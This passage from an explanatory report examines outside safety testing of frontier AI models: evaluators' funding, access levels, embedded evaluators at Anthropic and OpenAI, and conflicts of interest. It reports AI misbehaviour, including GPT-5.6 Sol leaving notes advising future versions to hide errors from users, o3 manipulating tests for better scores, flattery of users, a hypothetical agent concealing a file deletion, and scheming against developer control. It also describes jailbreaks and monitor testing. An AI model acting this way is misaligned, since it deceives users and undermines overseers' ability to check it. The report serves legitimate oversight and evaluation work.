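Experienced people also move between testers and developers in both directions. Barnes came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Testers who join a company can still use their skills, since companies run most of the tests and can act on the results directly, but their move leaves fewer people outside who can check what the companies report. Nonprofits recruit from one another too, which strengthens the group that hires without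 adding anyone to the field. For example, METR's technical staff now include Ryan Greenblatt, who became known for his research at Redwood Research.

METR would run short of money if hiring became easy. Paying all 35 employees the top advertised salary of $503,000 would cost $17.6 million a year, so its $71 million would last about four years, not counting computers or rent. With five times as many staff at that salary, it would last less than ten months.

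### What companies commit to safety themselves

The best-known figure for safety resources inside an AI company comes from OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised its new "Superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, for use over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by mid-2023, an amount that did not grow with later purchases. This is much less than a fifth of all its computing, which is how people often remember the promise. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since written that the company's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose OpenAI used as much computing in the first of the four years as it had secured by July 2023, and its use then tripled every year. Over four years it would use 1 + 3 + 9 +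 27 = 40 times the original amount. The promised fifth of the original amount would be 0.5% of that total.

Even so, OpenAI apparently didn't keep the promise. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%, which made the promise hard to enforce.

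In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of future, highly capable AI, and that departures had reduced this to about 16. He left out people who worked on the safety of current products, so his figures don't measure OpenAI's total safety effort. Still, by his count, the specialised team was small for a company with a very large research budget.

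In 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers to safety-related work, about as many people as UK AISI's technical staff, METR's staff and FAR.AI's researchers combined. The engineers were already on the payroll, had access to the models and knew the company's systems. A developer can therefore change the total amount of safety work within weeks by reassigning staff, while outside testers need years to recruit that many people.

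The number is limited evidence because engineers who repair a sandbox or improve a misuse filter aren't testers, though their work may do more for safety than another round of tests would. Reassignments can also be reversed quickly. To judge whether Anthropic has permanently changed its priorities, outsiders would need to know how many people worked on safety before, and how many of the 150 are still doing so a year later.

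Computing costs suggest that in-house spending on safeguards now exceeds the outside testers' combined funding. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the work it covers. If that work cost $1 billion a year, the monitoring would cost $200 million, slightly more than the $192 million that METR, FAR.AI, UK AISI and CAISI have between them. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the covered work, so the $1 billion is only an illustration, but it is small compared with the company's research budget.

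Budgets and counts of safety teams also leave out the progress a company gives up when it pauses training for safety. At market prices, the progress OpenAI gave up in its two-week pause may have been worth more than a year of METR's work.

Claims that companies spend little on safety are therefore hard to support, and so are the companies' own claims about how much they spend. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that people outside the companies have very few resources to check what happens inside them.

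### Which shortage matters most

METR currently has more trouble finding skilled people than finding money. CAISI's main problem is that its budget is too small to match METR's pay, and its changes of leadership also make its jobs less attractive. UK AISI has more staff than the other outside testers, but its flat budget will make it hard to add many more or match rising pay.

Computing power has been a limit inside companies, as Leike's complaint shows, because product teams can't use the chips that safety teams are using. Outside evaluators often avoid this problem by using donated computing. METR gets large amounts of free computing from the developers it tests, though it takes no money from them. According to Ottenheimer, METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had used a stolen key to spend roughly $600,000 of its credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. An organisation that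 was very short of computing would probably have noticed sooner, but the delay may equally reflect how thinly METR's 35 people are spread. METR's supply would also shrink if developers donated less.

More money or staff can't make up for a lack of access. Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. With twice as many researchers, it could have run more tests at once, but not a test that needed a week. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). That access let a few dozen people study how those companies use their models internally, which a much larger team without access could not have done.

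How much extra money helps testing depends on who receives it. CAISI could use it to hire a tester it can't currently afford. At METR it may go unspent until the right person applies, and it would probably do more good if it funded a training programme or salaries high enough to make up for the lack of shares. Where a developer allows only three days of testing, extra money for the evaluator does little until the developer agrees to a longer test.

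## How is testing organised, and what access do testers get?

AI companies do most of the testing of their own models and decide how much access outsiders get. Outside testers have usually had a few days with a nearly finished model. That began to change in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies with access to internal records. So far, Anthropic has given its main evaluator much more freedom than OpenAI has given any of its four.

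### Who does the testing

An in-house team knows the product, can test it at any stage and can talk to the engineers who fix it. In January 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 of the company's products. The team starts by asking what a system can do and where people will use it, because a mistake in a summary of a patient's records matters more than one in a short story. The team found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. One model that could read images resisted harmful requests in ordinary text but was much easier to jailbreak when testers wrote the instructions across a picture.

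Microsoft found some flaws in the software around the AI model. For example, a video-processing app had an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Someone who only chatted with the model would not have found this. But an in-house team has a conflict of interest, since it works for the company that wants to launch the product.

Developers hire outside experts for knowledge their own staff lack. A chemist can tell whether a model's recipe would work, and a native speaker can tell whether an answer in Hausa is an insult. Developers still choose the experts and usually the subject, so the experts are less likely to find problems in areas the developers didn't think to test.

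A bug bounty pays anyone eligible who finds a specified kind of flaw. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Bounties attract people with unusual skills whom a company wouldn't have known to hire, and they cost little when nobody succeeds. They are less useful for showing that a system is safe, because the best attackers may not take part. The experts who found universal jailbreaks for one version of Anthropic's filters worked outside its bounty programme.

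Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the external safeguards off, and they published the results that August. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary, reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried Anthropic's testers. Most of the models, with the exception of o3, flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

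A rival's tests are useful because they miss different problems. Anthropic explained that designing a realistic scenario involves so many choices that no single team can explore all the good ideas. A rival also has the staff and computers to do the work well, and no wish to see the other company's product succeed. But each company needs the other's permission, and relations can worsen quickly. The month the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. The exercise also left out GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

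Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can apply the same methods to several companies' models, and they don't depend on a product's sales. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as open-ended, meaning that the outside team uses its own methods to judge a particular ability. Such teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. How much they can discover depends mostly on what the developer lets them see.

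### What each level of access reveals

At the lowest level of access, a tester uses the public product like any other customer. This is enough to find jailbreaks and to compare companies, as FAR.AI did when it tried the same known attacks on four leading models. This kind of testing also covers the complete product, including filters that a special research version may lack. But the tester can't always tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The company may also close the account of anyone who attacks the product too aggressively.

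Testers who get a model without its safeguards can measure abilities that its refusals would otherwise hide. They can also switch each safeguard on and off to measure how much protection it adds. Technical information about the system helps testers too. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says this helped its team understand how the system was built. The CAISI team later found two security flaws in the released version.

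Access to a model's raw reasoning helps testers work out why the model did something. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file and reports that the file was missing. Without the reasoning, testers can't tell whether the report was a mistake or a lie. If the agent wrote "I'd better not mention the deletion" in its reasoning, they can tell that it lied. The reasoning may be incomplete, though, as when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Many public products show users only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a sentence like that one about the deletion.

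The next level of access includes checkpoints, training data and the rewards a model received. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer wouldn't accept. It proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

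There are two good reasons to give testers access to a model's training records and data. First, a model may learn to hide a habit that was easy to see earlier in training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. A tester with access to the training record could search for such notes, while one with only the final model would have to provoke the behaviour. Second, a good score means little if the developer trained the model on the test. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies whether models resist being shut down, gives the example of a shutdown test. Testers can tell whether a developer trained a model to do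 well on it only by examining the training data.

At the highest level of access, testers can read internal records and question staff. They can then check what testing a model cannot reveal, such as whether anyone watches the monitors, how long an alert goes unanswered, and who overruled whom before a launch. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research into its offices for six days after the attack on Hugging Face. That was long enough for METR to reach its own conclusion about the agents' motive, which differed from OpenAI's.

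### Assessing a company as well as its models

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March of that year. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress.

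According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. METR also used evidence from system cards, its own tests of public models, and a red-teaming exercise by an evaluator working inside a company.

METR assessed whole companies and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, without waiting for a launch. This makes sense because much of the danger now arises before a launch or without one. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so pre-release tests would not have covered it. The same model is also more dangerous in a company where nobody reads the alerts than in one where a monitor can stop it within minutes, but testing the model alone would give the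 same result for both.

The weakness of this method is that the four companies controlled what METR could publish. They also took part voluntarily, so a company that disliked the first report could decline to join the second, and METR could no longer compare all four.

### How little time testers get

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo had three days. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard for outside tests, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for testers' access, their independence from the developer, and what they disclose about how they worked. It gives 20 business days as the time that is often necessary.

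In April 2025 METR was already complaining that it had been given little time with o3 and o4-mini compared with the earlier o1. It expected that the models would have scored higher with more effort to elicit their abilities, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR had also caught o3 manipulating tests to get a better score. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

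A short testing period most weakens conclusions that a model can't do something. Testers need time to connect their software, identify failures caused by broken tools, fix those tools and rerun the tests. With only four days, they may have to report their first set of scores. Long tasks are also harder to test, because an agent that takes two days per attempt can make only two consecutive attempts in that time. Testers can run many copies at once, but they have to wait for one batch to finish before they can use its results to improve the next.

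Developers understandably keep tests short, because the final version of a model may exist for only a week or two before launch, and each extra week of testing delays sales. Early checkpoints partly solve this. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as launch candidates. Testers can use a checkpoint to get their software working and find the dangerous areas, then spend their few days with the final model on what has changed. But METR still found its time too short. An evaluator who works inside the company all year could avoid most of this rush.

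AEF-1 lets readers compare an evaluator's working conditions with a common standard, though it can't force a developer to allow 20 days. It also makes a week's shortfall easier to notice than it would be if the report only mentioned "external testing".

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei had promised to bring in such evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about release, talk to staff and report incidents. But Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators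 should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's work, but not for METR's.

Under an agreement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

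Most of these exclusions are easy to defend, because METR doesn't need to read customers' conversations to judge whether a monitor works. The ban on architecture is harder to defend, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would weaken one of the main ways of catching misbehaviour. METR might then notice the effect without being allowed to learn the cause. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters more generally that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that this had been a major obstacle in the talks.

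Publication had been another issue. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In the final agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. If METR wrote that Anthropic had removed the key evidence for a finding without good reason, it might embarrass Anthropic more than the evidence itself.

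Anthropic treats METR's terms as the top of three levels:

- Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions they can publicly dispute.
- The third has similar publishing rights and adds access like an employee's.

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio is at the first, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic lists freedom to publish as one of four conditions that an evaluator of frontier models needs, along with expertise, independence and enough access. SecureBio's review doesn't yet meet that standard, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

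Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because big banks have teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

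METR's six people can't check everything, but they can choose what to check without telling Anthropic in advance, which gives staff a reason to keep all of their records honest. The more important difference from banking is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and made the agreement voluntarily.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and described them as a first phase. It said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed in September. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),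 he welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms don't meet that pledge.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors:

- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
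- A model's reasoning would reveal it to a monitor.

Together, the claims form an argument that OpenAI could use in a safety case. If the fourth is false, for example, a clean record of internal use is weaker evidence, because the monitors might have missed the attempts. To check the claims, Apollo gets relevant code and training data, along with reinforcement learning records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and it can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering.

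Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a shorter and narrower pilot with OpenAI. For six weeks from early December, its staff were to examine some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests and judge how well these tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce gets raw reasoning from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts of past training and test runs. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

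METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. In a second exercise, which the two organisations had agreed only provisionally in November, METR would test OpenAI's monitors to find out what they can't detect. This resembles the most useful kind of red teaming.

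Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs in a pilot. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The pilot may well make the models safer, but it is closer to a debugging service than to a public audit.

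| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models |
| Access to staff | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague in alignment risk | People on OpenAI's approved list; Apollo can suggest more | Not among the main terms that Transluce has published |
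| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is bad | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | One report, with no results for internal-only models; an OpenAI oversight committee gets the full version |

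Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it informally only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof, perhaps in the logs. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers may never learn what the engineer said. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since informal remarks can be wrong, but it gives OpenAI power over some of the most useful information an insider can get.

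Transluce also cannot publish its results for internal-only models. If it found that an internal model behaved like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but not the public. The committee is part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company.

### Is this the access that OpenAI promised?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to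 involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee with a complaint about management.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about things they have learnt informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

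The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Apollo has called for employee-level access in future. The lack of standards is a poor excuse, because Anthropic had published much more generous terms a month earlier, which OpenAI could have copied. Still, the pilots are a real improvement on three days with a finished model. If Apollo can trace how a reward changed a model's behaviour over months of training, it will be able to answer questions that no earlier outside tester of OpenAI's models could. It would be reasonable to judge OpenAI by the second phase, particularly by whether it drops the approved list.

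### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to evaluators had become a sensitive subject at OpenAI before the pilots. On October 1, 2026, the company confirmed that it had fired three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

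The former employees say this was a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

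On October 8, the three published a letter asking OpenAI's leaders to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor the company's models, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also warned that the dismissals had frightened former colleagues. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR.

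OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside assessors, according to the statement in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

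The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information it believes the three mishandled, and the three can't prove that it had another motive. Balesni's fear about METR hasn't yet come true, since METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI chose in November. The worry about frightened colleagues is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith. Even if the three broke a real rule, their colleagues don't know which one, so an employee deciding whether to answer a METR researcher's question can learn little from this case except that answering may be risky.

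### Legal protection for researchers and staff

Researchers who test public products without an invitation take a legal risk. Most companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a researcher who looks for jailbreaks may lose their account and, in theory, be sued. In the United States, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. It is less clear whether the policy covers testing a chatbot for racism or dangerous medical advice, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

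In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies for a legal and technical "safe harbour". The legal part would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow ordinary rules for disclosing flaws. The technical part would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps with an independent body deciding who qualifies. Without technical protection, a company could stop unwelcome research by closing an account. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, the proposal needs someone to vet applicants and a rule that researchers report what they find. Bug bounties already offer some protection, but only for the products and flaws that the company has chosen to include. OpenAI's general bounty programme, for example, excluded jailbreaks when it started in 2023.

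Invited evaluators have a contract that permits their testing but requires confidentiality. They can lose access if they publish too much, so the contract's redaction rules matter more to them than anti-hacking laws.

The law gives company staff little protection when they talk to an outside evaluator. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish employees for reporting a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so an employee who reports a danger to one may not be protected.

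For now, staff can talk to outside evaluators only as far as the developer allows. Anthropic's agreement explicitly lets its staff talk to METR, while under OpenAI's list most employees must wait for approval. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that all developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. Such interviews would help most if the contract also specified what information staff may share and barred the company from punishing them for sharing it, because employees could then cite a written rule if a manager later objected.

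## Who pays outside evaluators, and does it bias them?

Outside evaluators get their money from donations, governments, investors and fees from the developers they test, and many also depend on developers for free use of their models. Nobody has shown that this support has changed a published finding about an AI model. But in other industries, inspectors have been more lenient with companies that chose and paid them. AI companies choose most of their outside evaluators, including those they don't pay.

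### Where the money comes from

METR relies mainly on donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI companies or, now, from their employees. In an older fundraising appeal, its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

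An evaluator funded by donations has to please its donors instead of customers. METR's donors presumably worry about AI, so a long run of reassuring reports could make it harder for METR to raise money. That would push METR towards alarming conclusions rather than lenient ones.

METR gets some of its money from governments, including funding from UK AISI and a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Public money comes with political pressure. The British department that runs AISI also promotes the country's AI industry, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the big developers.

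Investors back Vals AI and expect a return. A company that sells tests has a financial reason not to offend large potential customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

An investor-funded evaluator may also sell itself to a company it assesses. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Its shareholders also include a rival of OpenAI, Anthropic, which invested in 2025.

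Even METR can't avoid the pressure that comes with free access. NPR reports that METR disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". If a developer withdrew both free computing and access to its unreleased models, METR could raise money to pay for the computing but couldn't buy the model access anywhere else.

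Evaluators also need AI models to read the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's, and one of the models they used was OpenAI's. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, which it discloses, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

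Measures to protect trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on developers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The rule would make leaks to rivals less likely, but a small evaluator limited to one developer would find it harder to refuse bad terms.

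### METR's personal ties

METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It also said that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees. The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants. Those rules would generally treat an auditor as conflicted who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

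METR has since adopted a policy that balances "required skills and potential bias". Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably met the people they assess. This is a good reason to allow former colleagues on an evaluation team but a poor one to allow partners and housemates, whom METR could assign to assess a different company. METR has only about 35 employees, though, so each such exclusion removes a noticeable share of its expertise from the assessment.

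METR's record doesn't suggest that it shields companies it is close to. It contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack, and on November 5, 2026, it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that this was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like to hear that a company is speeding up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic disputed and that hurt its business would be a better test of METR's independence.

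### Do METR's donors own Anthropic shares?

In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic's rising value funds its own watchdog, METR. According to Bass, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz owns Anthropic shares that help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Bass's post drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without confirming it.

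The claim is partly true. Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Forbes had reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. It later put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

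Good Ventures' tax filing doesn't show whether the foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos found that the filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of public stocks, but groups private investments under general headings, so Anthropic doesn't appear by name.

The last step in Bass's chain, from these foundations to METR, lacks evidence. METR's public list of funders includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list isn't complete. Coefficient Giving does openly support FAR.AI and Epoch AI, which also test Anthropic's models.

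Some of METR's other donors are linked to early Anthropic investors. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor, and Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt among the participants. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which METR thanks by name. Tallinn was the source of a 2025 grant to METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, worth $548,000 including matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. That is less than 1% of what donors promised METR in its best six months. These records don't show how much of Anthropic Tallinn or Schmidt still owns.

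METR replies that it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but not the concern about donors who are shareholders. METR could address this concern by asking its largest donors what they own in AI companies and publishing the answers.

Anthropic's control over access threatens METR's independence more than a donor's stake in the company does, because Anthropic could end the arrangement itself. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, a foundation with 0.8% of the company would lose about $77 million, more than donors have recently promised METR. But this would bias a report only if a charity that gives money to reduce the dangers of AI cared more about the value of its shares, and METR's staff knew this and gave in.

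### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly to evaluate Claude, and Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also have a joint commercial operation, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. When Anthropic announced it, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the partnership would help clients use AI across their businesses. A damning report on Claude from Accenture's evaluators would therefore make the group's work harder. NPR found that neither company acknowledged this possible conflict in its press release about the evaluation.

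On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the conditions bar AI companies from owning or governing an evaluator, doing "other significant commercial business" with it, or making any reward depend on its findings. Accenture fails the second condition.

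Accenture comes closer to meeting Anthropic's own standard. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Even if all $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Accenture could survive without Anthropic far more easily than METR could work without access to models. But Accenture could still have a good reason to protect its evaluation business if it is profitable, even if losing it wouldn't be a disaster.

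Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". The company is right about the long term, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Until an experiment that ran for two years, the plants chose and paid these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the old system. In the other group, the researchers made several changes at once:

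- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, they tied part of the auditor's pay to accuracy.

The researchers also had independent staff measure pollution in both groups, so they could compare what auditors reported with what the plants actually emitted.

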